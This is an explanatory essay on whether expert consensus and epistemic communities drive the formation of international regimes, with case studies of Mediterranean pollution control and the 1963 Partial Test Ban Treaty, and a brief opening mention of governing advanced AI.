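# Scientific consensus, epistemic communities and the formation of international regimes

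## Regimes, scientific consensus and epistemic communities

International regimes are the principles, rules and decision procedures that states accept in one issue area, such as whaling, trade or the ozone layer, usually built around a treaty. Regime formation is the process by which states first agree on these rules. Many regimes deal with hazards that governments cannot see or measure without specialists, such as fallout from bomb tests, gases in the upper atmosphere or the decline of a fish stock. Scholars of international relations have therefore asked whether agreement among experts leads states to agree on rules, and if so how. The question now arises again for advanced AI, which might cause harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

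### What counts as a regime

The usual definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). In his account, a regime exists where states have come to expect the same conduct of one another in some field, and it consists of principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures. Norms are standards of behaviour that set out rights and obligations, rules require or forbid particular acts, and procedures are the ways states make and carry out joint decisions. Krasner's principles include beliefs about facts and causes as well as about right and wrong, so a scientific claim, such as that a certain gas destroys ozone, can be part of a regime as well as a reason for having one.

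Krasner also distinguished regimes from one-off bargains. In limited wars such as Korea, each side left certain sanctuaries unbombed, but he did not count this restraint as a regime because it rested on short-term calculation and behaviour changed when interests and power did.

Some scholars did not find this definition usable. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) reviews some twenty years of argument over it and finds scholars split on how to tell whether a regime exists. Some look at whether states behave as the rules require, others at whether states share an understanding of what is acceptable, and others at whether governments have put explicit rules in writing. Written rules are the most convenient sign for studying origins, since a text has a date. But written rules may change nothing, so effectiveness (whether members keep the rules, and whether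 the rules achieve their purpose) has to be studied separately. A regime is a set of rules and cannot act, unlike an organisation such as the United Nations, which can act and deals with many issue areas.

### From framework convention to protocol

States often form environmental regimes in two steps. They first adopt a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and procedures, and then a protocol, a further treaty under the convention that sets specific duties. The ozone regime is the standard example. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* of 1985 obliged its parties to take "appropriate measures", and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 specified what they had to do. This sequence lets governments commit to addressing a problem while they still disagree about how bad it is or what to do.

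Whether scientific consensus came before a treaty-based regime can depend on which date is taken as the regime's start. SPREP's *Introduction to Multilateral Environmental Agreements (MEAs)* (2025), a factsheet from the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment body, sets out the legal stages, which can be years apart. Adopting a text creates no obligations by itself. States sign, then ratify under their own constitutions, and the treaty binds them only once the required number have consented.

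### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the phrase "epistemic community" to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968. Students of treaties now use the definition that the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a domain, an authoritative claim to knowledge about policy in that domain, and four things in common. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, applied the four to the specialists behind health technology assessment, which is used to judge whether a treatment is worth public money.

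| Shared element | What Haas meant by it | Löblová's example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Principled beliefs that give members a reason to act | Public budgets should cover only effective, or cost-effective, treatments |
| Causal beliefs | A common account of what produces the problem, and of how policies would affect it | Decisions based on evidence distribute health resources better |
| Standards of evidence | Agreed criteria for weighing and validating knowledge | Analysts can assess the value of treatments and measure or classify their costs and benefits |
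| A policy aim | A common practical project, in the belief that it will improve human welfare | Bring in health technology assessment to cope with growing budgets |

Economists and engineers, as well as natural scientists, can be members of an epistemic community if society values their knowledge. Their advice need not be correct, because Haas was more interested in the political influence of experts than in whether they were right.

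Haas used whaling to show how epistemic communities differ from other groups involved in policy. Drawing on a case study by M. J. Peterson, he distinguished the cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against whaling. His test was whether a group would leave the policy debate if its causal beliefs collapsed, as an epistemic community would but an interest group would not. If new surveys found far more whales than anyone had thought, the managers would still want to hunt, and campaigners who object to killing whales would still object. The cetologists, if Haas was right about them, would have to revise their advice or withdraw it.

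A profession is not in itself an epistemic community. Economists share methods and a body of knowledge, but not one set of values or one policy project. Keynesian economists, a subgroup with its own beliefs and programme, can form an epistemic community within the profession.

Researchers have not always applied Haas's definition of an epistemic community strictly. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's introduction and judged that studies seldom identify a community by the four elements its members are supposed to share. More often, they use the term loosely for any experts who give policy advice. A case study can therefore show that scientists were present at a negotiation but provide little evidence about Haas's theory.

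### From uncertainty to coordination

Haas's argument starts with governments that do not know what they want. They are uncertain about how some physical or social process works and what a given measure would do to it, rather than about other states' intentions. Officials often do not notice this gap in their understanding until a crisis, or sometimes a scientific report, exposes it. This part of the argument fails if archives show that ministries had settled positions before any expert reported, knew the consequences of those positions, and kept them.

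Uncertainty must then lead policymakers to seek advice. Haas reported two explanations. In the first, officials defer to credible specialists because they need to understand the problem. In the second, leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing goals. Haas accepted that many requests are of the second kind, as when a minister wants cover for a decision or statistics that justify waiting. He added that experts called in for such reasons sometimes push policy further than the politicians intended. Timing is the best evidence of whether advice shaped a decision. If a minister requests advice after deciding, or consults one adviser after another until one agrees, that suggests it did not.

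Experts must next gain official posts. Haas argued, as he had earlier from pollution control in the Mediterranean, that a community gains lasting influence when its members work in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international bodies. The number of such posts was growing fast, as governments of 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. If policy changed in the same way in countries where the experts had no posts and no access, their entry into government explains little.

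Löblová compares an epistemic community that succeeded in influencing policy with one that failed. In Poland, specialists in health technology assessment ran workshops for health ministry officials. After some of these specialists gained influence in the ministry, they persuaded the minister that their method would solve urgent problems, including how to define a basic package of health services. A similar community in the Czech Republic pursued the same goal, but the country did not institutionalize the method. Both cases concern domestic health policy, which required no agreement from foreign governments, so they are evidence about experts' access to power, not about treaties.

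The change in how a state sees its own interest is the hardest step to demonstrate. Experts may tell officials where the national interest lies, or describe the problem so that officials work it out for themselves, for example by showing who would lose from inaction. Cross's summary of later studies, many of them about domestic or European Union policy, suggests that experts are better at setting the terms of a debate than at swaying the final decision, and have more influence on questions about natural systems with respected measurements than on social ones. Haas proposed a demanding test in which the researcher identifies a community's members and their beliefs, follows their activity, and compares the same government before and after they became active, as well as governments with and without such a community. It would count against his argument if a government changed its position with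 no expert community at work. It would also count against his argument if experts had given the same advice for years without effect, and the government changed its position only after a cheap substitute for the harmful product appeared or a stronger state threatened it.

The last stage is coordination, in which officials persuaded by experts in one state influence other states until national positions converge on something like the experts' policy. Haas thought that this cooperation could outlast the balance of power under which it began, a prediction that others can test. Evidence against the theory would include a treaty that states signed for payment or under pressure, without changing their views of the hazard, or a treaty whose terms bear no relation to the experts' advice. Experts can also drive states apart. Dunlop's studies of growth hormones and of rbST, a hormone that raises milk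 yields, found that expert communities in the United States and the European Union interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways, and each side used its own experts to justify a different policy.

Haas wrote that the distribution of power between states strongly conditions how far governments follow expert networks. He claimed that states still have room to choose within those limits, and that knowledge affects their choices. To support even this modest claim, a study has to trace whether and how experts influenced the decisions that led from uncertainty to a treaty, because a treaty can follow uncertainty without experts having had any effect.

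### Hazard consensus and remedy consensus

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a specific claim, though they may still dispute related claims. Two kinds of consensus matter for treaties. Hazard consensus is agreement that a harm exists, and on what causes it and roughly how bad it is. Remedy consensus is agreement on who should do what about the harm, and at what cost.

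Haas's "causal beliefs" cover both what produces a problem and what various policies would do about it. Negotiators also consider the two together. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes a fact-finding stage before treaty bargaining, in which states try to agree on the nature of the issue and the best international approach to it.

Experts can agree on a problem without agreeing on its remedy. Remedies distribute costs, and a chemist has no special authority on who should get what, or at whose expense. Expert agreement can also point away from a treaty, so knowing that experts agree is not enough to predict cooperation. Haas cited the talks on international commodity arrangements, where new knowledge produced a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

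A claim that experts agree means little unless it specifies what they agree on. Toxicologists might agree, for example, that a pesticide kills bees at high doses in the laboratory, but disagree about whether bees meet such doses in the field, whether the pesticide or a disease explains the losses that beekeepers report, and whether farmers would replace a banned product with something worse. A minister who cites scientific agreement in support of a ban could then be correct only about the laboratory result. The date and the choice of experts also matter, since toxicologists may reach a consensus before bee ecologists or agricultural economists do.

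### Power, interests and knowledge

Hasenclever and colleagues sort explanations of regimes into three families, based on power, interests and knowledge. Realists argue that regimes reflect what strong states want and can impose, and change when those states' strength does. Neoliberals argue that states create rules because each would be worse off acting alone. They often use the prisoners' dilemma, a model in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cognitivists, including Haas, argue that how a state understands its interests depends on what its officials believe about the world. Many realist and neoliberal critics doubt that experts have much independent influence, but Hasenclever and colleagues thought the three accounts could often complement one another. For example, a government may need scientists to show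 it that a problem exists and a powerful partner to get other states to act on it.

The claim that expert agreement leads to regimes has three versions, which require different evidence. The claim that consensus is sufficient can be tested against non-regimes, issues on which states considered binding rules and adopted none, where experts had already agreed on the hazard and perhaps on the remedy. A precautionary regime, one that states adopted before experts agreed that the harm was real or serious, would show that consensus is not necessary. Few scholars would defend either claim without exceptions. Testing the weaker claim that consensus makes a regime more likely requires comparing many cases, including those where no regime formed.

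It remains unclear whether scientific consensus comes before the regime. Haas read one study in his own collection, John Ikenberry's account of the British and American economists who planned the postwar economy, as a warning that experts could agree only in areas removed from the political struggle. If that holds more widely, low political conflict over an issue may produce both the consensus and the treaty, with neither causing the other. A regime can also come before consensus. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the Vienna Convention gave states a framework for research and systematic observation of the ozone layer before they had a protocol to apply. Where a treaty pays for the measurements that later bring experts together, their agreement is partly a result of the regime, and treating it as the cause overstates the experts' influence.

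## How experts gained influence inside governments around the Mediterranean

Haas developed his theory from a study of the Mediterranean, where governments with long-running quarrels agreed in the 1970s to control pollution in the sea they shared. The sea has only narrow links to other waters, and its water takes an estimated 80 years or more to renew itself, so pollutants that do not break down can build up.

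Between the late 1960s and 1974, officials in some coastal states began to call for action on pollution. Governments then knew little beyond what was visible, which was tar washing up on beaches, with tankers as the obvious source. *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007), drawing on Haas's *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), describes how a series of scientific meetings then revealed many other pollutants, the most important of which came from land.

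The choice of which pollutants to regulate also affected who would pay. The cost of rules on tanker oil fell mostly on shipping, while the cost of rules on factory waste, sewage and farm chemicals fell on each government's own industries and cities. The north-western states were highly industrialised, while several southern and eastern ones were poor and hoped to industrialise. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediene, said in the early 1970s that he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians.

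Governments also did not know how far pollution travelled. If currents, rivers or wind carried it from one coast to another, each state had a reason to care what its neighbours discharged, but if it stayed near its source, each state could mostly clean up its own coast alone. Kütting, in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, writes that people could see and smell the damage, but scientists had no consensus on where it came from or what to do about it. Researchers now think that pollution from land is concentrated along the coasts, which makes it harder to explain the treaties as simply a response to a danger that crossed borders.

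### The plan, the convention and the protocols

In 1974 the FAO drafted a treaty, but later that year the governments turned to the two-year-old UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP brought in forty marine experts from the region and drew up the much broader Mediterranean Action Plan, which the coastal states adopted in 1975. The plan combined a research and monitoring programme called MED POL, long-term economic planning, and a set of treaties. Its main objectives included helping governments to assess and control marine pollution and to form national environmental policies, according to the *Action Plan For The Protection Of The Marine Environment*, the text of the plan's second phase.

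The treaties followed the framework-and-protocol pattern. States signed the Barcelona Convention and two protocols in 1976, and the protocol on land-based sources in 1980.

| Agreement | In force | What parties had to do | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona Convention | 1978 | Cooperate against listed sources of pollution, try to set up monitoring, and name a national authority to run it | Specific limits on any pollutant |
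| Dumping protocol | 1978 | Ban the dumping of some substances from ships and aircraft, and require permits for others | Routine discharges, such as oil released when tankers load and unload |
| Emergency protocol | 1978 | Warn UNEP and any state at risk from a spill, and cooperate in the clean-up | Everything except accidents |
| Land-based sources protocol | 1983 | Ban or strictly limit listed substances that reach the sea through outfalls, rivers, runoff or the air | Emission limits and deadlines, which parties were to adopt step by step |

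Kütting criticizes governments for agreeing to what was administratively feasible and leaving out what was needed to protect the sea. Another treaty, Marpol, already covered oil discharges from ships, but not every Mediterranean state belonged to it. The protocol on land-based pollution dealt with the larger problem, but a government could sign it without committing to cut any discharge by a stated amount. A signature is therefore weak evidence that experts had changed what the government wanted.

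MED POL's first assessment of pollution sources suggested that up to 80% of the pollution came from activities on land. According to Frantzi, the researchers had made a rapid assessment without real measurements, and UNEP later withdrew the 1978 report because of errors. Its main conclusion still alarmed governments, which were then negotiating the protocol on land-based pollution.

### Haas's comparison of countries

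In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas asked why governments kept to the plan, a question other scholars had mostly neglected. He argued that the regime gave power to a group of experts, who then turned their governments towards new objectives. These experts, ecologists with allies in UNEP, wanted governments to deal with all types and sources of marine pollution together.

The ecologists first helped UNEP write the plan. National scientists then joined its projects, and some became advisers to ministries or took posts in the environmental agencies that governments were setting up. There they could argue for domestic controls and stricter treaties, supported by colleagues doing the same in other capitals. Haas compared countries with each other and over time, a method he later recommended to others. In Frantzi's summary, countries with strong experts took a deeper part in the plan and became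 its strongest supporters, and the reverse was true where experts were weak.

Algeria made one of the clearest shifts towards pollution control. It joined the Barcelona Convention only in 1981, five years after other states had signed, but in 1983 it joined the protocol on land-based pollution and passed a general environmental law. Egypt joined the convention in 1978 and created an environment agency in 1982. Haas linked the change in both countries to scientists who had worked with the Mediterranean Action Plan and gained influence over policy at home. The two cases are useful evidence because neither country belonged to the European Community, whose laws were pushing its members towards pollution control anyway.

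France fits less well, because it already had strong marine science and funding and did not need UNEP to build up its experts. Haas found that France, a major funder of MED POL, blocked money for studies whose results might weaken its position in the talks on the land-based protocol, where states were arguing over which pollutants to cover and how they travelled. Researchers completed two of the 13 projects that governments had agreed on by 1976. The unfinished projects included work on pollutants in the open sea, transport through the air and computer models of the sea, which were the studies most likely to show whether one country's waste reached another. The protocol still covered rivers and airborne pollution, so France could slow the research but did not keep those routes out of the treaty.

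Relations between Greece and Turkey also limited what experts could do. Haas described how an incident at sea between the two countries kept the negotiations tense, and he accepted that governments might neglect the environment when national power was at stake.

The evidence on whether expert influence lasted is mixed. Between 1999 and 2004 eleven countries, including Algeria but not Egypt, signed agreements to supply MED POL with monitoring data. UNEP's count of the data received for 1998 to 2004 includes none from either country. Egypt may still have been collecting data, since most countries that did not sign ran their own monitoring programmes. But the missing data suggest that both governments were less attached to the plan by then than in Haas's account of the 1980s.

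### Grants, laboratories and training

In the early 1970s the region had almost no marine science, especially in the south. UNEP paid for the plan until 1979 and directed most of the resources in MED POL's first phase to the countries with the greatest need. In *Mediterranean Action Plan*, Boxer (1978) listed training and equipment supply among the activities UNEP coordinated, and already reported problems with the data.

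The money also created positions. Each government named national research centres to take part in the projects, and the convention required it to name an authority responsible for monitoring. A laboratory that had received instruments and trained staff now had an official role, and its ministry depended on it for the figures the plan required. Some governments that had no environment ministry began monitoring too. The scientists gained colleagues abroad and a budget, and officials had a reason to consult them. The plan gained domestic supporters in countries where few people had previously studied the sea.

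The effects of grants and persuasion are hard to separate in the record. Scientists needed equipment to measure mercury before they could advise a ministry about it, but the same equipment gave their government a reason to stay in the plan whatever it thought about mercury. The best natural test came after 1979, when member states began to pay for the plan through a trust fund, with contributions set according to national wealth. The plan survived, and states signed the protocol on land-based pollution in 1980, which aid alone does not easily explain. Kütting points out, however, that the members did not fund the plan generously, and she takes this as a sign that they gave it low priority.

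Science also had less influence on policy once the laboratories existed. Ljubomir Jeftic, the plan's scientific adviser, expected monitoring to train young researchers, free senior ones for more original work and so give science a stronger role in policy. Kütting found that MED POL produced trained staff and many technical reports, but that governments rarely acted on them. The list of substances in the land-based protocol came from rules that the European Community and the Paris Commission, which covered the north-east Atlantic, had already written. This is evidence against the idea that the Mediterranean experts determined the treaty's content, although experts had also written the borrowed lists.

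### Aid, tourism and the northern states

Skjaerseth (1996), in *The twentieth anniversary of the Mediterranean Action Plan*, was less impressed than Haas. In Frantzi's account of his work, poorer states joined partly for training and equipment, and many governments valued the chance to build ties with countries they were usually in conflict with. These motives explain why so many governments joined a plan with vague goals, but not why some later passed their own pollution laws, which cost money and brought no grant. Skjaerseth's other possible explanation was that European rules required much of the same legislation. This works well for France, Italy and Greece but does not cover Algeria or Egypt.

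Tourism gave governments a reason to control pollution even without advice from ecologists. By 1990 the coast was receiving about 135 million visitors a year, who did not want tar on the beaches. This helps explain the early attention to oil, but it explains less well why the 1980 protocol also listed heavy metals and other poisons that bathers cannot see.

Haas answered two other rival accounts. If France, the region's leading power, had created the regime, the treaties should have covered mainly the pollutants France cared about, and support should have fallen as French dominance declined. Instead the range of pollutants grew, and both France and weaker states increased their support. If the industrial states of Europe, including France and Italy, had imposed the plan on the poorer south, the terms should have favoured the north, but Haas found that they were a compromise that represented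 both sides.

The reply works against a crude account of northern power but less well against one based on mutual gain. States that find a treaty useful can keep it going after the leading power declines, whether or not experts have changed anyone's mind, and Frantzi judged such theories the best guide to environmental cooperation in general. In Haas's comparison, commitment to strict policy could also be what brings experts into office. A government that has already decided to take pollution seriously will set up an agency and hire ecologists to staff it, so experts will be in office wherever policy is strict. Only the order of events within each country can settle this, and Algeria and Egypt are too few cases to support the whole theory.

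Haas later argued in *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes* that regimes change politics as well as reflect it. He cited his 1989 study as evidence that regimes draw in new groups with their own beliefs about cause and effect, contrary to Susan Strange's view that regimes are only by-products of power. On this reading, the Mediterranean experts owed much of their influence to the regime they had helped design.

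### Whether the sea became cleaner

Haas measured success by what governments did, and his evidence does not show that the water improved. Frantzi, working with Jon Lovett, examined MED POL's records for 1975 to 1993, but the data were too sparse to show whether the Mediterranean had become cleaner. The database held roughly 10,000 samples of metals and other trace elements in sea life and 4,000 of chlorinated chemicals such as DDT. Of the 812 stations that had tested for trace elements, 727 had fewer than 25 observations over the whole period. The best series for mercury came from one Israeli station, with 98 observations over six years, and showed no clear trend. The best series for PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had 16 observations over three years.

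Many coastal cities built sewage treatment plants, though some would have done so without a treaty. In 1997 the parties adopted a programme that finally set deadlines for the land-based protocol. Its targets included halving discharges of mercury, cadmium and lead by 2005 and phasing them out, as far as possible, by 2025. Every country then drew up a national action plan. Countries mostly estimated their discharges from standard emission factors because they had too few measurements.

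Frantzi also read the plan's documents and interviewed 25 administrators and scientists. Interviewees described a wide gap between what was scientifically correct and what was politically acceptable, and the convention had no permanent scientific advisory board like the one serving the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic. She concluded that Haas's theory probably explains how the regime formed but not how it now operates. Her own evidence concerns the regime's current operation, and she relied on Haas's history of its formation without testing it again.

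Later assessments use better methods but still find gaps in the data. After a 2017 review of the sea, UNEP published a decision in which the parties urged governments to fill these gaps and report regularly. UNEP's *Mediterranean Quality Status Report*, which covers 2018 to 2023, assesses whether the sea and coast meet a standard called Good Environmental Status. TRT World's *The Mediterranean is under stress, needs urgent action, says a UN report* covered another UNEP study and reported that plastic makes up half of the litter on the seabed. In December 2023, two years before the deadline for the heavy metals, the parties expressed concern about the pressure human activities put on the sea and its coasts. They named unsustainable consumption and production as the main drivers of environmental change in the region.

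## How fallout measurements and expert talks led to a partial nuclear test ban

Whereas UNEP helped to build one network of experts around the Mediterranean, each side in the Cold War brought its own experts to the talks on banning nuclear tests. Their measurements of radioactive fallout gave governments a reason to stop testing in the open air, and their studies of how to detect secret tests affected how much a treaty could cover. When states signed the treaty in 1963, experts still disagreed about how much harm fallout did and how well instruments could detect underground tests.

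### Castle Bravo and strontium-90

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what the designers had expected. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. In April the United States created a warning area of 400,000 square miles around its tests, according to the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964), in which government lawyers considered whether such tests were legal.

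Fallout is the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion. The heavier particles land near the test within hours. A large explosion also lifts fine particles into the stratosphere, where they can stay for months or years while winds carry them around the world. Scientists worried most about strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on pasture, passes into the milk of cows and goats, and lodges in children's bones and teeth.

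Exposure depended on where people lived and what they ate. In a UN debate in December 1958, India's delegate said that most strontium-90 had fallen between 10 and 50 degrees north, a densely populated band, although countries' measurements disagreed. The Soviet delegate argued that people who lived on rice or wheat absorbed far more of it than Europeans and North Americans, who took it in mainly through milk.

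### Making the evidence public

The UN General Assembly created a Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in 1955, on the initiative of the United States and India, with members from 15 countries. In its first report, in August 1958, the committee found that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage, and perhaps also harm to the people exposed. The members warned that their estimates might be too low or too high. They agreed that ending contamination from tests would benefit health, but they voted 10 to 3 against a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate halt, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* reported.

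In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret message of May 1958, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge wrote from the UN that few of the facts in the draft UN report were new, but that the UN's name would give them worldwide attention and increase the pressure to stop testing. The draft's most pessimistic assumptions implied that continued tests would cause up to 30,000 cases of leukaemia and 170,000 bone tumours a year. Lodge advised that if Washington was moving towards suspending tests, it should say so before the report appeared. He was worried about the report's effect on the public, and nothing in his message suggests that the draft had changed his own view of the hazard.

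The American chemist Linus Pauling appealed to the public directly. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. The petition showed that many scientists supported a ban, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on how much harm the tests caused, because many of the signatories had no special knowledge of radiation and biology.

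In St Louis, scientists and local volunteers looked for strontium-90 in children. Parents sent in baby teeth with a card about the child, and a laboratory at Washington University measured the strontium-90 in crushed samples. A tooth takes up strontium-90 as it forms, so teeth from children born in different years give a record of past exposure. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) put the collection at 320,000 teeth. According to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey* (2021), children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

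That figure cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not begin to lose their teeth until about 1969. The laboratory opened only in 1961, as the Missouri Encyclopedia notes. The survey results that Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, gave the US Senate in 1963 came from children born in the mid-1950s or earlier. Alvarez and Mangano credit the survey with an important role in ratification, which is plausible, but the negotiators had finished their work by then. The survey also measured only exposure. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand long-term radiation effects* reports that the survey's organisers did not follow the children up to see whether they became ill.

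### The dispute over low doses

Scientists could measure fallout in soil, milk and bone, but they did not know what harm such small doses did. One hypothesis was that harm is proportional to dose. The expected number of cancers is then the risk per unit of dose, multiplied by the average dose and the number of people exposed, so even a tiny dose would produce a large number if the whole world were exposed. The other hypothesis was that radiation does no damage below some threshold, in which case fallout might cause no cancers.

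The US Federal Radiation Council's *Health Implications of Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing through 1961* (1962) shows why nobody could settle how much harm fallout caused. The council estimated that all tests through 1961 would give the average American 60 to 130 millirems over 30 years, compared with about 3,000 from natural sources. Health effects were hard to demonstrate below 10,000 millirems, roughly a hundred times the fallout dose, and any cancers fallout caused would look the same as cancers with other causes. The council considered some genetic damage virtually certain, but its estimated ranges for leukaemia and bone cancer started at zero.

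It also noticed that scientists often seemed to disagree because they presented the same data differently. The added risk to one person was very small next to other accepted risks, but the total over a large population and several generations could be large. A committee of the Federation of American Scientists had made a similar point in September 1957, when it said that calling the risk either "negligible" or "alarming" was an oversimplification. The committee thought that governments should give fallout moderate weight in decisions about testing but decide mainly on other grounds.

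Governments chose the numbers that suited them. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958) records the Soviet delegate's claim that the committee's findings implied 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation if tests continued at the same rate. The American delegate stressed the wide margins of uncertainty. Sweden's delegate, the radiation physicist Rolf Sievert, gave reasons for both more and less concern. He said new research cast doubt on whether harm was proportional to dose, even for genetic mutations, and that the harm from long exposure to small amounts of strontium might turn out to be negligible. But he added that researchers had also found fallout particles radioactive enough to kill cells that touched them.

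The UN committee's second report, published in August 1962, stated that a final end to tests would benefit present and future generations, but it did not resolve the question of the threshold. Lawyers also disagreed about what the evidence proved. The Asian-African committee's secretariat drafted a finding that every test causes damage and that testing states should therefore be liable without further proof. Thailand replied that nobody had yet examined the evidence to the contrary. Japan, whose fishermen had been under the Bravo cloud, accepted that fallout could cause harm but still wanted claimants to prove actual loss. The treaty of 1963 therefore followed a partial consensus on the hazard. Experts agreed that tests exposed everyone to fallout and probably caused some genetic harm, but they could not say how many people would fall ill.

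### The 1958 Conference of Experts

From 1946 to 1957 the United States refused any arms agreement without a working inspection system, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, then agreed in May 1958. The American secretary of state expected the experts to need no political guidance, but Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the American delegation consisted of one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a "neutral" chairman.

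Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They could detect explosions in the air from several signals, including sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris, but only seismic waves could give the first warning of an underground explosion, and small earthquakes produce similar waves. The experts had data from a single underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 1957. They still agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, with 160 to 170 control posts on land, about ten ships, and inspections of suspicious sites. An American government working group had already judged detection practical "except for some underground tests", so officials in Washington knew the weak point of any treaty.

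Diplomatic talks opened on 31 October 1958. That same month the United States finished a test series called Hardtack II, which included seven underground explosions, five of them large enough to produce useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded that small tests were much harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. In January 1959 American negotiators presented the new data in Geneva, and the British prime minister told Parliament that they threw doubt on the proposed system. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data.

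Scientists from the two sides, with a small British delegation, met again in November 1959 and disagreed on almost everything that affected the conclusion.

| Point in dispute | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude (M) of a test of Y kilotons | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that size | 25,000 | 3,000 (at first 7,400) |
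| The American Benioff seismograph | The best instrument available | Distorts the signal |
| Exploding a bomb in a large cavity | Could weaken the signal up to 300 times | Has no effect, or strengthens the signal |

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and differ more as tests get smaller, so the dispute was greatest over the tests that were easiest to hide. Much of the difference came from choices about which readings to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look very oddly at anyone who did this.

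Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. On the American side, Albert Latter, who opposed a ban, and Hans Bethe, who strongly supported arms control, both defended the theory that a cavity could hide a test. Bethe was arguing against his own political preference, which suggests that at least some of the American case was sincere. Barth also found no instructions telling the Americans to disagree and no proof that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were poor enough to support both readings. The two delegations at this meeting lacked the common standards of evidence that an epistemic community in Haas's sense needs.

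### Inspections and the partial treaty

A seismograph might not show whether a tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear test, so inspectors might have to visit the site and look for radioactive debris. The two sides were far apart on who should inspect (Jacobson and Stein, 1966, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*). The West wanted permanent international teams that would routinely investigate unidentified events and exclude nationals of the country under inspection. Control posts alone would have needed about 10,000 staff, over twice as many as the UN Secretariat. The Soviet Union wanted inspections to be exceptional and subject to its veto, with the host country's own people doing most of the work alongside a few foreign observers.

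Better science narrowed this gap only a little. In August 1962 the United States offered fewer inspections and a smaller network of stations with national staff, because its research on detection had progressed. Soviet delegates dismissed these changes as details, since inspections would still be compulsory. By early 1963 Moscow was offering two or three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain doubtful each year, but the Soviet Union objected to foreigners investigating its territory at all.

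Negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Brazil suggested this at the disarmament talks in July 1962, arguing that tests in the air and in space were easier to control and more dangerous. The other seven non-aligned members supported a partial ban, and on 27 August the United States and Britain put forward a draft that needed no international inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it but changed its position the following summer. Negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

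### Fallout, the missile crisis and national interests

Fear of fallout explains the treaty's contents well. Its preamble refers to ending radioactive contamination of the environment, and the treaty permitted underground tests, which released little radioactive material. It did much less to limit weapons, since the superpowers went on testing underground and, as Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge, the build-up of weapons did not slow. However, negotiators would have banned almost the same tests if they had chosen those that were easiest to detect. Neither explanation fully accounts for the ban on tests in outer space, because those tests added little to fallout and the experts of 1958 had offered no specific means of detecting explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres.

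Fallout explains the treaty's timing less well. Eisenhower offered an atmospheric ban in April 1959, after the first UN report and Pauling's petition, but Khrushchev refused it. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war, with moving both sides to make a serious effort. The crisis may well explain why Moscow accepted in 1963 the partial ban it had rejected in 1962. It cannot explain the idea of a partial ban, because the Western draft was written two months before the crisis.

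Military interests also favoured the treaty. In 1958 each superpower offered to pause testing only around the end of a major test series, and American science advisers argued that a halt would preserve their country's technical lead. By 1963 both had completed large atmospheric series and could continue testing underground. Jacobson and Stein describe American policymakers as alarmed by the prospect of other countries developing nuclear weapons, and a ban made this harder. France and China, which were still developing their own nuclear weapons, did not sign, and atmospheric tests continued at a lower rate until 1980.

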